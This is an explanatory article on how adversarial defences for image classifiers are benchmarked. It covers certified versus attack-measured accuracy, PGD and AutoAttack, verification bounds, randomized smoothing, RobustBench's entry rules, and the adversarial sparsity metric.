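# Certified accuracy and finer metrics in benchmarking adversarial defences

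## What certified accuracy measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In images the alteration is often too small to see, so a model may label a picture a lorry when people still see a cat. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that such inputs were a security problem. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and named the phenomenon, as Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). Random noise of the same size rarely causes the error, so an attacker has to search for the right change, but the search takes little computation.

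A defence is a way of building or training a model so that small changes to an input don't alter its answer. Benchmarks rank defences by a single figure, the percentage of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each input within a fixed limit. An evaluator can attack the model and count the inputs it still classifies correctly, or try to prove for each input that no permitted change alters the answer. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof. Researchers turned to proofs because most of the early defences that seemed to withstand attack later failed against stronger attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives this history as the motive for certification.

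### What the attacker may do

Certified accuracy depends on a threat model, the set of changes the attacker may make. A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the usual threat model, the attacker may replace an image x with any valid image z whose distance from x is at most ε, called the radius. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) states this model formally. Evaluators normally also assume a white-box attacker, one who knows the model's architecture and every parameter.

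Distance here means a norm of the difference z − x, and the choice of norm changes what the attacker can do. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. An L∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, so the attacker can make large changes to a few values or small changes to many. Cohen and colleagues calculate that an L2 radius of 1.0 would allow a change of 255 to one pixel, 80 to each of ten, 25 to each of a hundred or 8 to each of a thousand. Less often, evaluators use the L1 norm, the sum of all the absolute changes.

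Evaluators usually choose radii by convention. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, the common choices are 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞, and *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2023) uses both. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, evaluators allow much larger L∞ radii of 0.1 and 0.3. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, points out that the upper limit is 0.5, because an attacker can then turn any image uniform grey. A model's robustness figure at one radius and norm cannot be substituted for its figure at another.

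### Four accuracies and their order

Take a test set of N inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, and a model f. Write B(xᵢ) for the set of all images within the radius of xᵢ, and A(xᵢ) for the finite set of images that the evaluator's attacks actually tried, xᵢ itself included. With # for "the number of inputs for which", the four accuracies are:

- clean accuracy = #( f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ) / N
- adversarial accuracy = #( f(z) = yᵢ for every z in A(xᵢ) ) / N
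- robust accuracy = #( f(z) = yᵢ for every z in B(xᵢ) ) / N
- certified accuracy = #( f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, and a verifier proves f(z) = f(xᵢ) for every z in B(xᵢ) ) / N

Robust accuracy is the main quantity of interest, but usually nobody can compute it because B(xᵢ) contains far too many images to check. The order of the four accuracies follows from their definitions. If a verifier has proved that the correct answer holds throughout B(xᵢ), then it does hold there, including at every point the attacks tried. If it holds at all of those points, it also holds at xᵢ. Hence certified ≤ robust ≤ adversarial ≤ clean.

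Ten inputs are enough to see the chain at work.

| Inputs | Correct when unmodified? | Attack finds an error? | Error exists within the radius? | Verifier proves stability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 5 and 6 | yes | no | no | no |
| 7 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 8 and 9 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 10 | no | no search needed | yes, the input itself | makes no difference |

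Clean accuracy is 90%, adversarial accuracy 70%, robust accuracy 60% and certified accuracy 40%. The evaluator sees all of these except robust accuracy, and knows only that it lies between 40% and 70%. A better attack would expose input 7 and lower the upper figure to 60%, while a tighter verifier would add inputs 5 and 6 and raise the lower figure to 60%. The gap comes partly from the attack's failure and partly from the verifier's, but the evaluator cannot tell from the two percentages alone how much each contributes.

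A verifier may well prove that the model's wrong answer on input 10 is stable. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate establishes that a prediction will not change, but does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions because the benchmark supplies the labels, which a deployed model does not have.

The chain also holds only for a fixed model, test set and threat model, so one defence's certified accuracy can exceed another's adversarial accuracy.

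### Measuring by attack

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training a network means adjusting its parameters to lower its loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. PGD leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Under an L∞ limit, each step moves every colour value by a small fixed amount η in whichever direction increases the loss:

δ ← δ + η · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), y))

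Here δ is the change made so far, y the true label, and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. The projection then sets any entry of δ above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε. Under an L2 limit, it instead scales δ down to length ε if it is longer. After many such steps, the evaluator checks whether the model misclassifies x + δ.

If an attack such as PGD finds a perturbation that makes the network misclassify an input, the network is certainly not robust at that input. If it finds none, the search may simply have failed. Croce and Hein traced many inflated robustness results to two features of PGD, its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network assigns almost all its probability to one class, the gradient of the cross-entropy can become so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, leaving PGD without a direction in which to search. On a published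 CIFAR-10 defence, they found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved little. Dividing the network's raw scores by a positive constant, which does not change any classification, made the same attack far more effective.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no tuning for each new defence. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls and restart from the best point so far. One keeps the cross-entropy loss, while the other uses a loss that does not change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, also uses the model's gradients but works differently from PGD. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the model, up to 5,000 times per image. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it produced a lower accuracy than the original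 paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

AutoAttack was proposed as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, allows for stronger attacks by reporting a second figure. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it listed over 120 defence models at the time, with each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and, separately, its best known accuracy. Since every attack yields an upper bound on robust accuracy, the lowest figure from any valid attack is the most informative.

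### Proving by bounds

A verifier tries to prove that no permitted change to an input can alter the model's answer. For each rival class, it looks for the smallest margin between the true class's score and the rival's score anywhere within the radius. If that minimum is positive for every rival, the answer cannot change. Computing the minimum exactly is NP-complete for standard networks of ReLU units (a ReLU passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero), so the worst-case running time of any known method grows exponentially with the size of the network. Most verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on the minimum, which is easier. If the bound is positive for every rival, it still proves that the answer cannot change, but a negative bound does not show whether it can.

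Bound propagation computes a range for every class score by passing ranges of possible values through the network, layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, the image has x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and the L∞ radius is 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, so the unit's result lies between −0.1 and 0.9, and after the ReLU between 0 and 0.9. The arithmetic is fast, but the ranges are loose because each step ignores that units depend on the same pixels. If a later unit subtracts one copy of this result from another, the true answer is always 0, yet the ranges allow anything from −0.9 to 0.9. Bounding each unit by straight lines keeps some of the lost dependence but takes more computation. Even so, Li and colleagues report that the tightest method that handles each ReLU unit separately usually certifies radii 1.5 to 5 times smaller than an exact method would.

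Exhaustive search can close that gap on small networks. When the bounds are inconclusive, a branch-and-bound verifier picks a ReLU unit whose input might be positive or negative and splits the problem into those two cases. The unit is linear within each case, so the bounds tighten. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a real error. Li and colleagues, whose comparison runs to 2022, report that such tools could handle about 100,000 units within several minutes for networks trained to suit verification, and about 10,000 for other networks. The proofs also need sound arithmetic. Their survey cites work that exploited floating-point rounding errors to fool some exact verifiers.

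Another route limits the network's sensitivity in advance. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves by more than L times the distance its input moves. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid L for the whole network, though for an ordinary network the product is too large to be useful. Designers therefore build layers with a constant of 1. For L2 changes, the theorem that Brau and colleagues present then certifies the radius

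(top score − second score) / (√2 · L)

If the top two scores are 2.1 and 1.2 and L is 1, the certified radius is about 0.64, so the input counts toward certified accuracy at radius 0.5 but not at radius 1.0. Computing this certificate takes one ordinary run of the network. It is harder to train a network constrained in this way to classify well and with wide margins.

Certified accuracy depends on both the model and the verifier. Li and colleagues tested networks trained specifically for two bound-propagation methods. Those methods certified high accuracy, but other verifiers failed on the same networks. A low certified accuracy can therefore mean that the model is not robust, or that it is robust but the verifier cannot prove it.

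### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing was long the only workable method of certification for networks large enough for ImageNet, a benchmark of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. It replaces any base classifier with a smoothed classifier that is easier to reason about. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, and returns the label that the base classifier predicts most often. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies still largely overlaps the original distribution, so the proportion of copies given each label cannot change much.

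Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how far. Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives its most common answer on a noisy copy. Then the smoothed answer cannot change within the L2 radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The proof considers every base classifier with the given p_A and picks out the one that would lose most votes when the image moves by δ. That classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, and its winning share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. The share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below R. Beyond R the flat-boundary classifier really does change its answer, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A alone.

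A fuller version of the formula also uses p_B, the probability of the runner-up label: R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Evaluators usually get the shorter expression by assuming the worst case, in which the runner-up takes all the remaining votes. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that the fuller version can certify inputs whose top label gets less than half the votes, but requires more delicate statistics.

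Suppose σ is 0.5 and the evaluator has established that p_A is at least 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, R is about 1.16. If the label is right, this input counts towards certified accuracy at radius 1.0 but not at 1.25. In the worst case, a change of length 1.0 would cut the winning share from 99% to about 63%, which is still a majority, and a change of length 1.25 would cut it to about 43%. It remains unknown whether any change of length 1.25 defeats this model.

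The evaluator cannot observe p_A directly and has to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' procedure uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely label, and a separate 100,000 to count how often that label appears. A standard binomial calculation then gives a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. To reach a bound of 0.99, the label must appear for about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies. If the lower bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains, and the input counts as a failure at every radius. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 10,000 test images would produce at most about ten wrong certificates on average. The ordering of the four accuracies therefore holds with high probability rather than certainty, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier inside it.

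The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound on p_A is slightly below 1, so the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5, as Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. At the same σ, 100 unanimous votes would certify a radius of at most 0.75. More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to recognise. In Cohen and colleagues' 2019 ImageNet results, the best noise level for radius 0.5 gave 49% certified accuracy and 67% clean accuracy, while the best for radius 3.0 gave 12% and 44%.

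Smoothing with Gaussian noise works well for L2 limits but poorly for L∞ ones. The usual conversion divides the L2 radius by the square root of the number of colour values in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, the L2 radius of 1.16 becomes an L∞ radius of about 5/255, which is below the customary 8/255. For a 224-by-224 ImageNet photograph, the same L2 radius becomes less than 1/255.

### Whether accuracy should be the headline

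In 2023 Olivier and Raj proposed adversarial sparsity, a finer measure that reflects how much of the permitted region one must search before finding a successful adversarial change. They still concluded that "accuracy (certified or not) should likely remain the primary metric for benchmarking strong defenses". This conclusion covers both certified and adversarial accuracy, so it does not favour proofs over attacks, and the robustness figures in their own experiments came from attacks. In the same sentence, they recommended finer metrics for the research process, where the aim is to understand a defence rather than rank it.

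Some researchers would instead measure how many changes succeed, not merely whether one does; Olivier and Raj's metric is the leading example. Others would estimate the probability that a random change causes an error, because they consider the worst case too severe a standard for many uses. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the security claims made about certificates, because a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of class, and the certified class may itself be the result of an attack. Users of certificates also disagree about how to summarise them. Sun and colleagues want the field to abandon the average certified radius, a popular single-number summary. A benchmark that keeps accuracy as its main measure must also decide whether to report the accuracy measured by attacks or the accuracy certified by proofs, which can differ widely for the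 same model.

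## The case for accuracy as the headline number

The case for ranking defences by worst-case accuracy, whether attacks or proofs supply the figure, begins with what an attacker needs.

### One success is enough

An attacker needs only one change that works to make a model misclassify an image, no matter how many other changes would also have worked. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the resulting asymmetry, in which a critic can refute a defence by showing one way round it, whereas its designer must show that no attack can succeed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore ask evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who will spend as long as it takes to develop the best attack.

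They apply the same reasoning where nobody expects an attacker. Suppose a system fails in one random case in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, so testers could hardly tell this system from one that never fails. A deliberate search for the worst case might find the failure. If even a powerful adversary cannot make the system fail, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't.

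This argument applies to each input separately. The benchmark averages across inputs, but an attacker who can choose which image to alter can defeat a model with 60% robust accuracy by picking an image from the other 40%. Robust accuracy suits cases where the attacker must use a given image, such as one that a content filter would otherwise block, but may alter it in any permitted way.

### A claim that others can test

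A robust accuracy of 60% means that, for six test images in ten, no permitted change causes an error. Clean accuracy is measured in the same unit, so a reader can easily see how much accuracy a defence loses on unmodified images. Carlini and colleagues want papers to report both figures. They point out that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are rare and the errors they cause do little harm.

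An accuracy claim is also easy to refute. Athalye and colleagues give 90% accuracy within an L∞ distance of 0.031, when the attacker has full white-box access, as an example of a complete claim. Anyone who has the model can try to lower that figure. On a test set of 10,000 images, each additional image that an attack causes the model to misclassify lowers it by 0.01 percentage points, whichever method the attack uses.

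Separate scores for separate attacks don't give a ranking. Defence A may do better against one attack and defence B against another, and one of those attacks may simply be weak. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each image over all the attacks, and only then averaging over images. Suppose two attacks each break a different half of the test set. Reported separately, each leaves the model with 50% accuracy. Combined image by image, they leave it with 0%. In general,

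mean over images of (worst result over attacks) ≤ worst over attacks of (mean result over images)

and only the left-hand side counts an image as lost whenever any attack succeeds.

### Defences reported attack by attack

Defence papers once commonly reported results against a range of attacks, some of them weak. A popular one was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. Olivier and Raj recall that a defence could do well against some attacks and badly against others, which suggested that robustness had several aspects. Their example is defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015 and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke in 2016. Carlini and Wagner later evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

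By 2018 most designers tested against stronger, multi-step attacks such as PGD, and some new defences appeared to withstand those too. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which leave the attacker without a useful gradient even though changes to the input that fool the model still exist. Under each paper's own threat model, the team broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They could not reduce the robustness claimed for the other two, both of which used adversarial training (training the model on attacked inputs).

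Thermometer encoding shows how a defence can hide the gradient. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Raising the value to 0.67 does not change the row. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when they ran the model, but replaced its steps with gradual ramps when they computed the gradient. This gradient was slightly wrong but accurate enough to find adversarial examples. For defences that process the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, because the gradient for one draw does not reliably predict the gradient for the next.

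| Defence | Data | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which "purifies" the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding the image from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
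| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, images first classified correctly | 32.8% | 0% |

The designers of the random resizing defence considered an attack over a larger set of random choices and dismissed it as computationally impossible, but averaging over random draws made it practical.

The second row of the table matters most for ranking. Adversarial training alone gave about 50% accuracy at the same radius. Adding thermometer encoding raised accuracy to 80% under the designers' attack but lowered it to 30% under the stronger one, so the weak attack had put the two defences in the wrong order. The designers had also used the weak attack to generate the training examples, so the model never learned to resist anything stronger.

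### Guidance for evaluators

Drawing on this experience, Carlini and colleagues advised in February 2019 that a defence paper should first state its threat model, meaning what the attacker wants, knows and can do. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system should remain secure even when the attacker knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. This allows random numbers generated anew for each input but rules out a fixed random vector added to every output, because an attacker can work out the vector by subtraction.

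The evaluator should then mount adaptive attacks, designed for the finished defence by someone who knows its details. Running existing attacks on their default settings is not enough, because their developers tuned them against earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to try as hard as they can to break their own defences.

An evaluator whose attack fails also needs to know whether the defence or the attack is responsible. Several checks, some of which Athalye and colleagues had already suggested, can expose a faulty attack:

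- An attack with many steps should succeed more often than one with a single step.
- A larger radius should bring more successes, and at a very large radius accuracy should fall to the level of guessing.
- Attacks that use the gradient should beat attacks that don't.
- Random sampling should not find errors that the gradient attacks missed.
- Doubling the number of steps should bring no further successes. If it does, the attack stopped too early.

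Carlini and colleagues warn against using their checklist to certify defences. They write that there are probably completely ineffective defences that would pass every item, and that some of the strongest known defences don't meet them all. They also wanted more independent checking, because by their count only one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from the three main machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them, although almost all the original papers had tried adaptive attacks. The accuracy of most of these defences fell to that of an undefended model.

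The tools for this already existed. Many designers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had chosen a loss function that was a poor guide to success, so even maximising it might not have produced an error. Tramèr and colleagues generally used simpler attacks than the original papers had, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They offered their code or adversarial examples to every defence's designers, and all but one team, which did not reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

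The failure of all thirteen defences shows that neither peer review nor a designer's own adaptive attack was a reliable safeguard. It does not give a failure rate for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose papers to illustrate different ideas, and they do not claim that the underlying techniques are worthless. Along with the 2018 study, the result is strong evidence against counting a failed search as robustness, but weaker evidence against finer measures in general, since an evaluator could in principle measure partial protection with a strong attack. Olivier and Raj, who want such a measure, agree that the field was right to give up weak attacks.

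### RobustBench's rules

A public leaderboard needs a test that its maintainers can run the same way on every entry, which is difficult if someone must design an adaptive attack by hand for each defence. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) resolved this conflict by restricting which defences could enter. They had noticed that defences that withstood standard attacks but fell to adaptive ones often shared the same few features. They argued that a standard attack would be accurate enough for most defences without those features.

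The benchmark fixes the data, the norm and the radius in advance. It uses the customary CIFAR-10 radii for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes), and an L∞ radius of 4/255 for ImageNet. Each entry needs a public paper and normally a copy of the trained model. The maintainers run AutoAttack on the model themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures. The leaderboard marks models trained on extra data because they have a clear advantage.

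Anyone can still submit an adaptive attack on a listed model, and if it beats the existing attacks, the model's best known accuracy is lowered. For the three leading CIFAR-10 entries in 2021, the best known accuracy was within 0.06 percentage points of the accuracy under AutoAttack. This suggests that AutoAttack missed little that other known attacks could find on those models, though a better attack could still exist.

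AutoAttack can overestimate a listed model's accuracy under attack even when the model follows the rules. One such model replaces the usual ReLU units with a function that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero, so that tiny changes to the image switch many units on or off. Its paper reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack brought this down to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues then reached 7.40% by restarting Square Attack, the ensemble's gradient-free member, 30 times instead of running it once. Square Attack had found many errors after the gradient attacks failed, which suggested that 18.50% was still too high. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the gradient attacks' result.

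The leaderboard excludes three kinds of defence:

- **Zero gradients.** Some models round or otherwise quantise the input, so the gradient is zero. Attacks that work without gradients are weaker, and the ramp technique has to be fitted to each defence.
- **Randomness.** If the model makes random choices when it classifies, the attacker's gradient estimates become noisy, and averaging over draws does not always suffice. The answer for one image can also change from run to run, so robust accuracy itself needs a different definition.
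- **Optimisation at inference.** Some defences run a search of their own before they classify, for instance for a cleaned-up version of the image. Computing gradients through that search is very difficult or extremely expensive.

These exclusions narrow the benchmark's coverage. The rule against randomness keeps randomized smoothing out of the ranking, even though it provides certificates. Defences that adapt to each input at test time are missing too, because they usually need an optimisation loop. The maintainers recognise the anomaly of leaving out certified defences. Their description of RobustBench says that defences of the excluded kinds, except those with provable guarantees, often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. The project's website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, refers readers interested in verified robustness to other publications.

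The single scale therefore covers only the defences that the rules admit, and a defence's absence from the table is not evidence that it is weak. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, and they promise to lift them once reliable standard tests exist for the excluded kinds. Until then, they prefer to leave a defence out rather than list a figure that might be drastically inflated. That is reasonable for a ranking, given how many of the broken defences had relied on zero gradients or randomness. The table is less suitable as a guide to which ideas deserve research, since its best entries were all variants of adversarial training with PGD.

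Adversarial training has held up under this scrutiny. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts it and randomized smoothing among the defences that withstand adaptive evaluation, although adversarial training scales poorly to large models and does not carry over from one threat model to another.

### The all-or-nothing objection

Olivier and Raj consider a defence that eliminates 99% of the successful changes around every input. Its robust accuracy would be 0%, the same as an undefended model's, and researchers would call it broken. A different defence that completely protected 30 images in 100 and did nothing for the other 70 would score 30%. They argue that worst-case accuracy favours defences that are totally effective for some inputs over defences that are partly effective for all.

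Security researchers reply that attackers do not draw changes at random. Suppose one permitted change in a billion around some image causes an error, and the defence reduces this to one in a hundred billion. Someone guessing at random would need about a hundred times as many guesses. An attacker who follows the gradient may need only a few more steps, or none, because successful changes were already far too rare to find by guessing. On this view, even a real delay matters little. Athalye and colleagues write that if an attack takes ten seconds on one model and one second on another, the first is no more robust. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic threat models describe an attacker who can compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

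If the remaining 1% were hard to find, attacks would fail and the defence's adversarial accuracy would be well above 0%. People who favour worst-case metrics would distrust that figure, because better attacks later found what earlier ones had missed in many published defences.

The reply holds for an attacker who has a copy of the model, can test as many changes as necessary in private, and can deliver the chosen change exactly. It also holds for some attackers without a copy, because adversarial examples often transfer between models. An attacker can therefore prepare them on a similar model and use them on the target.

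The case for accuracy is weaker when an attacker can only query a live system. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks without gradients can need more than 100,000 queries, and an operator who limits or monitors queries would gain protection from a defence that multiplied that number. Olivier and Raj make a similar point about real-world settings where changes are harder to craft than on research datasets. When the only threat is random variation, removing 99% of the failures makes failure a hundred times rarer, at least if every change was equally likely.

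Olivier and Raj also suggest that a partial defence could be a useful component. Two defences that each remove a different part of the successful changes would both score 0% alone but might do better together. Athalye and colleagues report that an ensemble of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member, but a designer who has only the two 0% scores cannot tell whether a particular pair would be an exception.

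## The case for measuring how many perturbations succeed

Olivier and Raj designed adversarial sparsity to measure the partial protection that robust accuracy ignores. A direct measure would be the share of permitted perturbations that succeed, but under an L2 limit successful perturbations are far too rare for random sampling to estimate that share. Scoring defences by how many attacks they withstand would mean relying again on the weak attacks that had misled the field. Olivier and Raj therefore kept the attack strong and restricted the region it may search. If the attack usually has to search a large region to find a successful perturbation, such perturbations are presumably sparse, which is how the metric got its name.

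### Defining sparsity

Olivier and Raj consider only changes that use the attacker's whole budget, because strong attacks such as PGD nearly always do so. Under an L2 limit, these changes form the surface of a sphere. Under an L∞ limit, they keep only the changes that raise or lower every colour value by exactly ε, which are the vertices of a cube. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so its cube has 2³⁰⁷² vertices. Write Δ for the full-budget changes, scaled to unit size. The adversarial set of an image x consists of the changes that alter the model's answer:

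Adv(x) = { δ in Δ : f(x + εδ) ≠ f(x) }

The measurement of L∞ sparsity starts with a random vertex u and a random order of the n colour values. At size m, the attacker may choose the sign of the change for the first m colour values, while the other n − m keep the signs they have in u. These choices give a region of 2ᵐ vertices, which grows from u alone at m = 0 to the whole cube at m = n. The smallest m at which the region contains a successful change is the sparsity for that vertex and order. The sparsity of the image is the average over all vertices and orders.

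Suppose an image has three colour values and the only successful change is (+, +, −). If u is (+, −, −), the attacker succeeds at m = 1 when the second value comes first in the order, but needs m = 3 when it comes last.

For L2 changes, the region is a spherical cap of all changes within an angle α of a random direction u. The cap widens from a single point at α = 0 to the whole sphere at α = π, and sparsity is the average angle at which the cap first contains a successful change. In both cases, higher sparsity should indicate a more robust image.

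### From a search region to a number of perturbations

Olivier and Raj derive a relation between L∞ sparsity and the number of successful vertices, k, when those vertices lie at independent, uniformly random positions. A region of size m contains 2ᵐ of the 2ⁿ vertices, so a given success lies outside it with probability 1 − 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ. All k successes lie outside it with probability (1 − 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ)ᵏ, and this is the probability that the sparsity exceeds m. The average of a whole number that is never negative equals the sum, over m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the probability that it exceeds m. Hence

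E[AS] = Σ (1 − 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ)ᵏ = Σ (1 − 2⁻ᵐ)ᵏ, with m running from 0 to n

The second sum has the same terms in the opposite order. Its terms are close to 0 when 2ᵐ is much smaller than k, and close to 1 when 2ᵐ is much larger. The change happens around m = log₂k, so about n − log₂k terms are near 1. With n = 3,072 and k = 1,024, the sum is about 3,061.7. Olivier and Raj prove that the sum lies between (n − log₂k)/4 and n − log₂k + 1.58.

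Sparsity is therefore a logarithmic scale. Halving the number of successes raises sparsity by about 1, and removing 99% of successes raises it by less than 7. For L2, the same argument gives the integral of (1 − g(α))ᵏ from 0 to π, where g(α) is the share of the sphere inside a cap of angle α.

The link between sparsity and the number of successful perturbations depends on the successes being scattered uniformly, and Olivier and Raj describe a case in which it fails. If a perturbation succeeds whenever it raises one particular colour value, half the cube's vertices succeed. The sparsity is 0 when the attacker starts at one of these vertices. From any other vertex, the attacker succeeds only on reaching that colour value in the random order, which takes about 1,536 steps on average. The overall sparsity is therefore about 768, whereas the same number of successes at uniformly random positions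 would give about 1.

Successful perturbations also come in clusters. According to *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), they form a dense space of at least two dimensions that fills a negligible fraction of all possible inputs. Olivier and Raj allow for clusters by modelling the adversarial set as k caps of equal width. Sparsity then depends on the width as well as on k, so it can be used to compare the sizes of two models' adversarial sets only if their clusters are about equally wide. Olivier and Raj assume this in their experiments and leave measuring the width to future work.

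### Estimating sparsity by attack

Olivier and Raj add one operation to each step of PGD to search a restricted region. Under L∞, the attack resets every colour value outside the first m to its value in u. Under L2, it splits the change into a part along u and a part at right angles to u, shrinks the second part until the angle between the change and u is at most α, and rescales the result.

A binary search then finds the critical size. If the attack succeeds at the midpoint of the remaining range, the search continues in the lower half, and otherwise in the upper half. Ten halvings narrow 3,072 possible sizes to a range of 3. Olivier and Raj repeat this for 100 random directions per image and average the results. Each attack uses 20 gradient steps, so one image requires 20,000 steps. That takes a few seconds for a ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer image classifier) on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti,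 a consumer graphics card.

The choice of directions adds little error. For L2, the standard deviation across directions was below 0.022 radians, which gives a 95% margin of at most about ±0.004 radians with 100 directions, though Olivier and Raj state ±0.002. Results vary much more across images. On an undefended model, the standard deviation across images was 0.144 radians for L2 and 52.8 colour values for L∞, so an average over 1,000 images has a margin of roughly ±0.009 radians or ±3.3 colour values.

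A more serious error occurs when the restricted attack misses a successful perturbation, because the binary search then moves on to a larger region and overestimates sparsity. Measured sparsity is therefore an upper bound on true sparsity, just as adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A defence that hides the gradient could raise measured sparsity without removing any successful perturbations.

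### Models with no robust accuracy

Sparsity is easiest to interpret when every model in a comparison has an adversarial accuracy of 0%. Every image is then vulnerable in every model, so the averages cover essentially the same images. Olivier and Raj made several such comparisons in 2023, using CIFAR-10 at the usual radii.

They began with defences that process the image before classifying it, all of which stronger attacks had already broken. JPEG compression discards fine detail, feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels, and spatial smoothing replaces each pixel with a typical value from its neighbourhood. They attacked the JPEG defence using a version of the compression with a usable gradient. For the other two, they computed the gradient as if the processing step left the image unchanged.

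| Defence on a ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | L2 sparsity | L∞ sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0.180 | 56.8 |
| JPEG compression | 77.1% | 0.161 | 80.9 |
| Feature squeezing | 87.8% | 0.178 | 60.1 |
| Spatial smoothing | 74% | 0.147 | 77.7 |
| Squeezing and smoothing together | 74.5% | 0.174 | 86.6 |

In the L∞ column, JPEG compression gains 24.1 over the undefended model and spatial smoothing gains 20.9. The paper's text gives these gains as 20.9 and 18.7, which do not match its table. Feature squeezing alone gains 3.3, about the size of the sampling margin, but it adds 8.9 when combined with smoothing. Olivier and Raj conclude that these defences offer "non-negligible protection against some perturbations", and that researchers were wrong to attribute their apparent success entirely to obfuscated gradients.

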